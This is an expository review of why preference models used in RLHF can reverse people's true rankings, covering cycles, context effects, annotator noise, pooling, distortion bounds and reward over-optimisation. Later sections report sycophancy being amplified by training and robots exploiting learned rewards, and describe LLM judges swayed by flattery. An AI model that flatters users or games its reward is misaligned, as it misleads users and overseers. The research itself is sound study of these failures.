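| a and b | First (3 against 0) | a | 95% | b |
| b and c | Third (2 against 0) | b | 88% | b |
| c and a | Second (2.5 against 0) | c | 92% | c |

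People choose a over b, b over c, and c over a, so no set of scores can reproduce all three majorities. If annotators compare the pairs equally often, the fit orders the options by their average win rates, which are 52% for c, 51% for a and 46% for b. The best option, b, comes last, though the fitted scores are close (0.06 for c, 0.04 for a and −0.10 for b). The triangle check would easily detect the problem, since the three log-odds add up to 7.5 instead of 0.

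Cycles violate even weak transitivity, which people's choices usually satisfy. This means few people can be deciding by a single feature most of the time. Bower and Balzano's main example of human choices violates only strong transitivity. In a survey that asked which of two legislative districts was more compact, district A beat district B 100% of the time and B beat district C 67% of the time, but A beat C only 70% of the time. Bower and Balzano suggest that A's outline stood out against either of the others, whereas B and C looked so alike that people had to consider every feature. Differences in how difficult the comparisons were could also explain the violation.

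The model also assumes that a person's true ranking uses all the features. Someone who really cares only about large differences would be right to choose option a.

### What a third option changes

Other effects appear only when people see three or more options together. Suppose a shopper is choosing between a cheap camera, x, and a better but more expensive one, y. Srivastava and Schrater, in *Rational inference of relative preferences*, list several ways in which a third camera can change the choice between them, including these:

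| Effect | The third camera | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | Costs more than x and takes worse pictures, but is still cheaper than y | More people choose x |
| Compromise | Is better than y and even more expensive | More people choose y, which is now in the middle |
| Similarity | Is almost the same as x | The third camera takes choices mainly from x |

The attraction effect can occur even if nobody chooses the third camera. That camera is worse than x in both respects but not worse than y in both, so it makes x look better by comparison. The similarity effect can change which option is the most popular. If 60% of shoppers prefer x to y and half of them choose a near-copy of x instead, x and its copy get 30% each and y becomes the most popular with 40%.

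Attraction, compromise and similarity effects occur only when people see at least three options, because each is a change in how people choose between two options when another appears. Salience can affect choices even when only two options are shown, because the features that stand out depend on which two a person is comparing. Detecting a preference cycle takes three options, but people can produce one while seeing only two at a time.

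The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to longer lists makes each option's share proportional to its worth, so the ratio between the shares of x and y should stay the same whatever else is on the list. Li and Zhao (2023), in *Pacos*, tested this by asking 647 people to choose a seller of bathroom scales from each of two lists, where the sellers differed in price and reputation. On the first list, 45% chose seller 3 and 40% chose seller 4. On the second, 25% chose seller 3 and 53% chose seller 4.

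The lead of 5 percentage points on the first list could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 3.6 points. The shift between the lists, from a lead of 5 points to a deficit of 28, is much too large to be due to chance. The other sellers may not fully explain the shift, because people also favour certain positions on a list.

Data from isolated pairs cannot contain attraction or compromise effects. But developers can turn a choice from a longer list into pairs by recording that the chosen option beat each of the others. Li and Zhao point out that this discards information about what else was on the list. If each choice of seller 3 or 4 counts as a win over the other, seller 3 has more wins than seller 4 only when more than 85% of the data come from the first list.

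### Choosing a bet and putting a price on it

The form of the question can reverse a preference even when the options stay the same. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 261 male students to choose between pairs of bets and later to name a price for each bet on its own. One bet in each pair was more likely to win and the other had a bigger prize. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) quote one of the pairs:

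- a 97% chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1
- a 31% chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50

The two bets are worth $3.85 and $3.93 on average. Students who chose the likelier bet often put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation, people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards for the bet's other features. They have no such starting point when they choose between two bets, so the prize influences the choice less.

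Some students were consistent in both answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one who had made the same choice three times and priced each bet three times:

| Bet | Average payoff | Times chosen | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points, otherwise lose 150 | 385 | 0 of 3 | 500, 650, 550 |
| B: 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points, otherwise lose 100 | 386 | 3 of 3 | 400, 400, 400 |

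The six prices and three choices all fit the same pattern, so random errors are an unlikely explanation. When Lichtenstein asked, the student said he was satisfied with his bids and choices. A utility estimate based on his choices would rank B first, but one based on his prices would rank A first. We cannot tell from the average payoffs which ranking is right, because they are almost equal. His prices look mistaken, though, since all of them exceed the average payoffs and his price for B equals the most that B could pay.

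Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found the reversals outside the laboratory, among customers of a Las Vegas casino, both for bets that lost money on average and for bets that made money. Noise around a stable preference is harder to rule out in data from whole groups, as O'Donoghue and colleagues found when they compared choices with valuations.

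### Judging answers together or one at a time

In an experiment that the psychologist Christopher Hsee published in 1996, people said how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. Among people who saw only one, those who saw the one with 10,000 entries offered more. Hsee argued that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad.

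The judgment that uses more information is probably better for a dictionary, but this is less clear for a chatbot, because users normally see one answer at a time. A side-by-side comparison can reveal an error that a reader would otherwise miss, but it can also draw attention to a difference in style that no user would notice.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared the two kinds of judgment for chatbot answers. Annotators scored single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, said which of two answers they preferred or that the two were equal. The researchers converted the scores into preferences and checked 500 pairs:

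| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Scores and comparisons agreed | 41% |
| One gave a tie and the other a preference | 45% |
| They preferred opposite answers | 14% |

Ties therefore account for most of the paper's headline figure, that the two formats disagree about 60% of the time. But when both formats produced a preference, the preferences were opposite in about a third of cases. In one example, annotators who compared two answers favoured the denser one and found the other dull, while annotators who scored the dense answer marked it down for being dense.

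Disagreement between people may also explain some of these reversals, because different people may have scored and compared the same answers. Even when four annotators all compared the same pair, the fourth agreed with the majority of the other three only 63% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement. But the language model GPT-3.5 gave both kinds of judgment on 42,000 pairs, and its scores and comparisons also favored opposite answers in more than a third of the cases where both showed a preference.

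Whether people scored or compared answers also affected which system seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained system won 45% of the time and the score-trained system 39%. Unselected answers won 34% of the time. When people scored the answers, the score-trained system did slightly better.

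Later studies have mostly tested language models as judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers that a judge had rejected to sound more confident, use more words or flatter the user. The rewriting reversed about 35% of the pairwise judgments but only 9% of the preferences based on scores. When two answers followed the same formatting instructions equally well, their scores were tied in at least 85% of cases, whereas the judges rarely declared a tie when comparing answers directly. This suggests that comparing answers exaggerates irrelevant differences. However, judges that give many answers the same score may miss real improvements.

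In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that LLM judges' scores agreed least with their pairwise comparisons when the answers were similar. The two matched in 46% to 78% of cases when the answers came from models of very different ability, but in less than 42% for every judge when all the answers came from one model. Ties probably explain part of the drop. The judges also seemed to change their criteria from pair to pair, much as people do when different features stand out. When a judge wrote down its criteria once for each question, its judgments changed with the order of presentation 16% less often.

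*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) likewise found that different ways of asking language models about the same preferences gave very different results. It adds that people are inconsistent too, so a developer needs to know whether the models are less consistent than the people they replace.

### Is there a true order to reverse?

An estimate can reverse a person's preference order only if the person has one. If people construct their preferences while answering, using whatever the question brings to mind, there may be no earlier order for the estimate to reverse.

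One way to investigate this is to repeat a question. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, including their number of dependent children, the years of life they would gain and their past violent crimes. Participants answered 60 questions per session, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six questions appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order each time.

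The 404 participants who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the question. They changed least when one patient was ahead in seven of the eight respects, and more when the advantages were evenly divided. These rates slightly understate how inconsistent people are, because each person's usual answer is identified only after they have responded. Someone who flipped a coin six times would depart from their more frequent result only 34% of the time on average. Even the highest rate, 20%, is well below that, so most answers were not random.

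Keswani and colleagues argue in their preprint that the changes are not just random noise, because people changed their answers more on questions they found difficult. But they measured difficulty by how close a participant was to indifference, and the Bradley–Terry model also predicts more changes near indifference. Their stronger evidence is that models fitted to a participant's separate sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some participants came to use fewer features, while others changed in no clear direction. A developer has reason to prefer the later answer if someone changed their mind after reflection, but not if they were tired or distracted.

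Choices between chatbot answers may be less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators who saw the same two answers again chose the same one as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons, that difference could be due to chance.

### Annotators who do not notice a swapped answer

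*Choice blindness* is the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with a different one. In the first experiment to show it, participants picked the more attractive of two faces in photographs, the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph, and most participants explained why they had chosen it.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 online annotators each choose the better chatbot answer in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, Wu presented the rejected answer on the next page as the one the annotator had selected and asked them to justify the choice. Annotators did not report the swap in 91% of these 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 never reported one. One annotator had chosen an answer that explained why the name Lucifer is linked to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which confused Lucifer with the planet itself, the annotator praised it as specific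 and accurate.

Nine of the 39 annotators who reported no swaps nevertheless described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Together with the 11 who reported at least one swap, they made up 40% of the annotators.

The swap came after the choice, so it could not have made the choice arbitrary. Annotators saw only one answer on the second page and may have forgotten the other. But the experiment does show that people can give fluent reasons for a preference they did not express, so asking annotators to justify their choices is a poor test of whether they meant them. The annotators also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which is more worrying for the choices themselves.

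Wu also told 15 language models that they had preferred the answer they had just rejected. Nine of them almost always corrected this false claim. But when the models had first given only a letter, without reasons, four became significantly more likely to accept the claim. For one of the four, DeepSeek-R1, the acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

### Annotations without a preference

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some annotations express no attitude. The idea comes from 1960s survey research, which found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Such people answer to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. The paper distinguishes these non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which draw on real considerations but depend on which ones come to mind.

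The examples come from two public datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A third, rating how harmful requests were, gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

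In the paper, the researchers classified 57% of the inconsistent scores for identical answers as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. These percentages describe only 44 cases, which the researchers selected because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so they do not show how common non-attitudes are. The classification also relied partly on content: the researchers assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so all the inconsistencies about greetings and similar content counted as non-attitudes. For requests with the same meaning, annotators' harm scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

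Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Their verdicts were not necessarily better, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent whatever they think. Removing inconsistent annotators may therefore partly select for strict ones.

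Random answers can invert the estimated order of two options if they are more common for some pairs than for others, even though they cannot reverse a majority by themselves. Suppose that annotators who have a view choose b over c 90% of the time and a over c 80% of the time. If 60% of annotators have no view about b and c and pick at random, b's share falls to 66%. If only 10% have no view about a and c, a's share falls to 77%. With c fixed at 0, the fit then scores a at 1.2 and b at 0.7, which reverses the order implied by the annotators who have a view.

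People without a view can also systematically favor one kind of option, such as the longer text. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stress could have a similar effect on annotators, but they have not yet tested this.

### Stable preferences behind changing choices

People can also change their answers because their preference is weak. If a person chooses *a* over *b* 75% of the times they face the choice, the log-odds are 1.1, and a reward model can reasonably rank *a* slightly above *b*. The repeated choices between chatbot answers are consistent with this explanation. If every pair had the same choice rate and the two choices for each pair were independent, 68% agreement would mean that people picked their preferred answer 80% of the time.

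Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument for constructed preferences, as long as the variation reflects considerations that matter to the person. They reject it for non-attitudes and for changes caused by the wording or order of the question. A choice rate of 75% means little if an equally good wording would change it to 25%.

It is also hard to argue that no true order exists when the options have a known value, as with the phone plans. For matters of taste or moral judgment, calling an estimate inverted requires a standard for the true order, such as what people choose after reflection or how satisfied they are with an answer when they use it.

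Andrew Howes and colleagues showed in 2016 that context effects, too, can arise when someone has a fixed preference order but only noisy information about what each option is worth. A third option then provides evidence about the other two.

A small example shows how this can work for the attraction effect. Suppose option values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a person's first impression of each option contains a random error with the same distribution. The best guess of an option's value is then half the impression. If the impressions of a and b are 1.0 and 1.4, the best guesses are 0.5 and 0.7, and the person chooses b. Now suppose there is also an option d that makes an impression of 1.0 but is plainly worse than a on every feature. Knowing that a is better than d raises the best guess for a to 0.9 and lowers the guess for d to 0.1. The guess for b stays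 at 0.7, so the person switches to a, although their preferences have not changed.

Srivastava and Schrater use an older example in which a diner prefers salmon to steak but switches to steak on learning that the restaurant also serves frog legs. The diner takes the frog legs as a sign of a good chef, who is less likely to ruin a steak. Srivastava and Schrater conclude that a theory of choice should give up fixed utilities. But the diner could always prefer a well-cooked steak to salmon and salmon to a burnt steak, and change only their belief about which steak they will get.

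Under these explanations, switching to a is a sensible response to the evidence, but the reward estimate can still be wrong. Option b may be better, and a reward model that never receives d will treat the choice as ordinary evidence that a is better. The reasoning also fails if someone created d by making a worse copy of a. In that case a was certain to beat d, so its win is no evidence that a is good and gives the person no reason to switch.

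## When choices from different people are pooled

A reward model fitted to many people's choices can reverse the order of two options even if each person has stable preferences and usually chooses well. Suppose 60% of annotators value a above b by 3, and the other 40% value b above a by 6. Option b is then better on average by 0.6, since 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.6. If each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with a noise scale of 1, the share of choices that favour a is

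0.6 × σ(3) + 0.4 × σ(−6) = 0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.57

A single fit to the pooled choices therefore scores a above b by 0.29. This has the same structure as the soup and stew example, with different people in place of different days.

The inversion happens because choice rates level off as preferences get stronger. Someone with a gap of 3 picks their preferred option 95% of the time, and doubling the gap raises this only to 99.8%. The supporters of b care twice as much as the supporters of a, but they are fewer and their choices are hardly more consistent. Noisier choices would reveal more about preference strength, and with a noise scale above about 2.3, most of the pooled choices would favour b. Shirali and colleagues found the same effect in their example of answers x, y and z. With equal sampling, the fit wrongly ranks x above y, but doubling the noise scale corrects the order.

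### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats disagreement between annotators as one case of hidden context. The utility of option a is u(a, z), where z is anything the reward model does not receive, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions. The pooled rate of choosing a over b is the probability, across all values of z, that u(a, z) > u(b, z), with ties counted as half.

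A Bradley–Terry model fitted to choices pooled from different people provably ranks the options by Borda count (average win rate), as in the earlier result for balanced data. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a separate score for each option. The result also holds with the usual penalty on large scores.

For an annotator who chooses without noise, an option's win rate depends only on its place in that annotator's ranking. The Borda count averages these places, whereas average utility also takes account of how far apart the options are. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the two disagree:

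| Option | Utility | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

Everyone who values b at 1 values a at 0. In direct comparisons, 60% choose a over b, 60% choose a over c and 90% choose b over c, so the majority in each pair favors the option with the higher average utility. The fit still ranks b above a, with estimates of 1.17 for b, 1.03 for a and 0 for c, because b's large majority over c raises its average win rate. An inversion can therefore occur even when no majority outvotes a minority with stronger feelings.

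Except for some unusual distributions, the fitted order matches average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option. This condition fails in the example because opinions of a vary much more than opinions of b. The risk of a reversed order is greatest when some options are much more divisive than others.

Under the theorem's assumptions, the estimates also preserve the true order of any pair on which everyone agrees. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses this property to recover a shared safety penalty from the choices of people with different goals.

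Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of mixed instructions on reward models for chatbots. Half of the labels showed which of two answers was more helpful, and the other half showed which was less harmful. The researchers then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot, each with one safe and one harmful answer:

| Labels used in training | Harmful answer scored higher |
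|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% |
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% |

In the original dataset, the prompts mostly revealed which instruction the annotators had followed. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite instruction. The 25.1% comes from data in which the instruction is hidden, so it may be worse than the result on the original data.

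### Why anonymous choices cannot reveal the average

If everyone valued a above b by 0.29, a would again receive 57% of the choices. Option a would then be better on average, whereas b is better in the opening example. The two populations produce identical data, so no method can determine from anonymous choices alone which option has the higher average utility.

Shirali and colleagues proved a more general result, which covers any number of options and any continuous formula for choice rates. Without information about who answered, no method can find the order of average utilities more often than by chance using an amount of data that depends only on those averages.

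The simplest of the three proofs starts with any population and multiplies everyone's utilities by 100. It then adds people who value every option at 0 until the original people make up 1% of the total. The average utilities stay the same, but at least 99% of the population now chooses at random. Larger multipliers, with correspondingly more added people, bring all the choice rates as close to 50% as desired. Since this works for any starting population, every possible order of the averages is compatible with data that look almost like coin flips, and a method that receives such data can only guess the order.

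Knowing who made each choice can help if people choose more than once. In the opening example, two choices by the same person between a and b would agree 94% of the time. If everyone preferred a by 0.29, the two choices would agree only 51% of the time. But if people never changed their answers, even a complete record of who chose what would show only each person's ranking, not how strong their preferences are.

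Survey data suggest that disagreement between people often affects the fitted order. Shirali and colleagues estimated how different groups of Americans valued the answers to 1,519 survey questions. For 20% of the questions, changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons would change the Borda ranking, a sign that no single Bradley–Terry model fits the pooled choices. For the question about electric vehicles, the third of the four answers was the Borda winner under equal sampling, although none of the three political groups ranked it first. The fourth answer, "not at all likely", had the highest average utility.

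They also simulated three types of user: one preferred long chatbot answers, one short and one medium-length. A reward model trained on their pooled choices ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as average utility. A second model, trained only on labels that all three types agreed on, reached 93.9%. Pooling therefore accounted for about 4 percentage points of the error rate in this test.

### Annotators who differ only in noise

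Annotators may agree on how good each option is but differ in how carefully they choose. Each of them still picks the better of two options more than half the time, so the pooled majority is right for every pair. The Borda order is also right, because for every annotator the better option has a higher win rate against any opponent. If the pairing is random and every pair gets the same mix of annotators, the fitted rewards are in the right order and only the sizes of the gaps between them are wrong.

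The estimated order can be wrong if careful and careless annotators see different pairs. In the earlier example with a common standard, the choice rates put a above the better option b. The same rates would arise if specialists compared a with c while hurried crowd workers compared b with c.

An inversion can occur even when every pair gets the same mix of annotators, if the pairs are not chosen at random. Suppose half the annotators have a noise scale of 1 and the other half flip coins. The coin flips keep the pooled rate of choosing the better option below 75%, so large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones. A gap of 2 gives log-odds of 0.80, but a gap of 4.5 gives only 1.07. Now suppose a is 4.5 better than c, and b is 4 better than c. Annotators compare a with c directly, but they compare b with an option halfway between b and c, and that option with c. The fit then places a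 1.07 above c and b 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60 above c, so it ranks b above a.

When annotators also disagree, the careful ones have more influence. Suppose half value a more than b by 1 and have a noise scale of 0.5, while the other half value b more than a by 1.2 and have a noise scale of 2. On average, the annotators value b more by 0.1, but 62% of the pooled choices favour a.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

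Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how harmful such errors can be. They set every utility between 0 and 1 and assumed that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with rationality parameter β. When β is 5, someone who values one option at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time.

The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 means no loss. The bounds depend on the quantity

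K = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

| Method | Distortion | At β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one choice per person | At least K | At least 2.5 |
| Nash learning | K | 2.5 |
| RLHF, with no limit on changes to the starting model | More than K and at most K² | Between 2.5 and 6.4 |
| RLHF, kept close to the starting model | Can grow exponentially with β | |

For large β, the distortion of RLHF is at least about β, twice that of Nash learning, when there is no limit on how far the model can move from its starting point. If RLHF has to keep the model close to its starting point and the two options in a pair are not drawn independently, its distortion has no upper bound.

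K measures how much the logistic curve bends. It equals the curve's slope at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and β. To see why no method can do better, suppose that β is 5 and 2.5% of people value option a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 97.5% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.01. All the pooled choice rates are 50%, so nothing in the data distinguishes a from the other options. Yet a's average utility is 0.025, about 2.5 times that of any other option. With many options, a method that guesses will almost always pick a different one.

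The exponential loss comes from comparisons with a common standard. Suppose β is 10 and one person in 5,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often (0.025% of the time against 0.022%) because of its few supporters. If nearly all the data are comparisons with c, the fit ranks b above a, although a's average utility is 500 times as high. Option c would be better than either, but if a system must stay close to a starting model that almost never produces c, it has to choose between a and b, and it picks b.

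This example is extreme, since the error occurs only if annotators compare a and b with c more than about 21,000 times as often as with each other. The bounds describe the worst possible population, not typical losses. If developers draw the compared answers from the starting model, the worst distortion that Gölz and colleagues know of is about β.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in more than half of the pooled choices. It does this without giving each answer a score. The mixture is a Nash equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each propose an answer and the one that people prefer wins. Gölz and colleagues note that, without a limit on changes to the starting model, Nash learning is the same as a voting rule called maximal lotteries.

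If one answer beats every other in direct comparisons, Nash learning always gives that answer. In the example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, it picks a, the option with the highest average utility, whereas RLHF picks b. Nash learning can also handle cycles. Suppose a third of people rank three answers x, y, z, another third y, z, x and the rest z, x, y. Then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two to one. No set of scores fits these choices, but Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time.

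Its distortion bound follows from the fact that no system beats the learned mixture more than half the time, including the one with the highest average utility. Because the logistic curve can bend only so much, a system that wins at most half the time against the mixture can have an average utility at most K times the mixture's. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that the guarantee also holds with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, if the mixture is compared with systems that move no further.

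Nash learning can still choose the option with lower average utility. In the opening example, it always picks a because 57% of the choices favour a. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) adds that the guarantee applies to the population as a whole, not to groups within it, so some groups may do much worse.

### Several orderings in one language model

Language models often supply preference labels in place of people, and a single model's answers can resemble the pooled choices of a group. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks. The tasks were to choose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two US cities and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model saw every pair in both orders and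 with four wordings.

The models violated strong transitivity more often than a single ranking with the same noise for every item could explain. This was still true when the researchers analyzed each wording and order separately. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

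Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models. For each answer, the mixture draws one model's ranking at random, then either follows it or, with some probability, flips a coin. They held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices for those pairs. In most cases, the mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with the largest gains for moral dilemmas and half-lives.

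Several rankings from one model can reflect confusion about a fact rather than several sets of values. In two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings, which together accounted for 41% of its answers, Denver was the third-largest city on the list, while in its main ranking Denver was 41st. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough in every task except jokes, where it needed about three.

The results do not prove that the models contain separate rankings. Choices can also violate strong transitivity when some pairs are harder to judge than others, and a model that attends to different features in different pairs can produce cycles. Chawla and colleagues did not test the mixture against either explanation, and they acknowledge that the rankings have not been independently confirmed.

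They also fitted the mixture to people's answers to the moral dilemmas. One ranking, which favored protecting children and pregnant women, accounted for 59% of the comparisons. Another, which favored protecting doctors, executives and other law-abiding people of high status, accounted for 26%. A single reward model would combine these opposing rankings into one.

### Average utility or a vote

Calling the opening example an inversion assumes that we can compare the strength of different people's preferences. But choices measure each person's preferences only in units of that person's own noise. The supporters of b may choose with half as much noise as the supporters of a, rather than care twice as much. Their gap would then be 3 in the units used for the supporters of a, and the average would favour a by 0.6, even though the choices would be exactly the same. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling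 with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a similar result for models in which each answer has its own noise.

A voting rule avoids this problem by giving everyone's ranking equal weight. It also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be dangerous. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The average utility is 1.33 for both long and short summaries and 1 for medium ones. But two-thirds of users prefer a medium summary to either alternative when the two are compared directly, so many people would consider it the fairer choice.

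Another of their examples supports choosing by average utility rather than by vote. Suppose 90% of users slightly prefer one answer, valuing it at 1 and the alternative at 0.5, but the other 10% find the first answer offensive and value it at −10. A vote selects the offensive answer, even though its average utility is −0.1, compared with 0.5 for the alternative.

Average utility is also convenient for training, because a system trained to maximise people's total expected utility needs to know only the average utility of each answer (*The Sign Estimator*, 2025). Shirali and colleagues argue that any sensible way of combining utilities must be a weighted sum. Adding a constant to all of one person's utilities does not change their choices, so it should not change the combined ranking. This rules out, for example, judging each answer by the lowest utility it gives anyone. However, the argument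 does not determine the weights, and if each person's unit of utility is also arbitrary, equal weights have no special status. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of weights a social and policy question, and suggest that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

Holding a vote also requires choosing a voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count can fail to choose an option that beats every other in direct comparisons. This happened to option a in the example with three options. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to RLHF. Under this theorem, if a rule always produces a consistent ranking of three or more options, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks each pair independently of the other options, then one person's preferences decide the ranking.

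*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) describes judging a voting rule either by whether it satisfies principles such as these or by its distortion. Nash learning does better than RLHF on distortion and always selects an option that beats every other. Another weakness of the Borda count is that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. Someone who wants a to come first can choose against its closest rival in every comparison, even when they prefer the rival to the other option.

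## What a wrong model of choice does to a trained AI system

When developers train a system on a reward model, errors at the top of the ranking matter most, because the system learns to produce whatever scores highest. Suppose a reward model puts the worst of 100 possible answers first and orders the other 99 correctly. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs (2%) are in the wrong order, but a system that always gives the highest-scoring answer will always give the worst one.

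A less thorough search makes the same mistake less often. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If each of the 100 answers is equally likely every time, the chance of keeping the worst one grows with N:

| Answers generated (N) | Chance of keeping the worst answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

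Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, ideal training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(k × reward), where k is higher when the penalty is weaker, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the soup and stew example, the worse option's estimated reward was 0.41 higher. A system that initially chose each option half the time would, after training, choose the worse one 60% of the time with k = 1 and 98% of the time with k = 10.

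Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to work out when training makes an unwanted trait more common. Their main case is sycophancy, in which a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief. If a share p of the starting model's answers have the trait, training changes that share by

p(1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / M

Here M₁ is the average of e^(k × reward) over answers with the trait, M₀ is the average over the other answers, and M is the average over all answers. If 10% of answers agree with the false belief and score 1 point higher than the rest, their share rises to 23% with k = 1 and 94% with k = 5. The exponential gives most weight to very high scores, so a few overrated answers can make the trait more common even if answers with it score lower on average.

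### Why held-out choices do not reveal an inversion

Developers usually test a reward model on choices held out from its training data. These come from the same kind of annotators under the same conditions, so they contain the same bias. In the soup and stew example, people choose the worse option 60% of the time, so a reward model with the inverted order predicts 60% of held-out choices correctly, while one with the true order predicts only 40%.

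A test on held-out choices can rate the wrong reward model above the true utilities, even if people usually choose the better option. In the example where people compare a and b only with c, the fitted scores for a, b and c are 2, 1 and 0, and the true utilities are 1, 1.5 and 0, so the fitted scores reverse the order of a and b. Both predict that a and b beat c, so both are right in about 81% of held-out choices. But the fitted scores also match the choice rates exactly, which gives them a higher average log-likelihood, at −0.47 per choice compared with −0.52 for the true utilities.

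Checking whether annotators agree with each other may not help either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that annotators who work under the same conditions may share the same bias.

### High test accuracy and poor behaviour

A reward model can pass the usual tests and still produce poor behaviour when its training labels contain no human bias at all. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained simulated robots to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon and scratch an itch. A program labelled 52,326 pairs of movements for each task according to the task's true reward. The researchers then trained some robots on the learned reward and others on the true one:

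| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward | Learned reward's scores for the two robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45 and 3 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 and 124 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 17 and 10 |

In every task, the learned reward scored the worse robot higher, so the poor results did not come from a failure to find high-scoring behaviour. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. Speed correlated slightly with success in the training data, which contained no examples of a robot spinning like this. The feeding robot moved its spoon towards the back of the person's head. Most training movements approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model had learned to reward moving further in that direction, even past the mouth.

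Tien and colleagues tested spurious features and choice noise separately. Joint angles and speeds do not affect the true reward in the reaching task. Hiding them from the reward model greatly improved the robot's behaviour, and each one left visible made the behaviour worse. Hiding irrelevant features did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading feature was the position of the spoon, which does affect the true reward.

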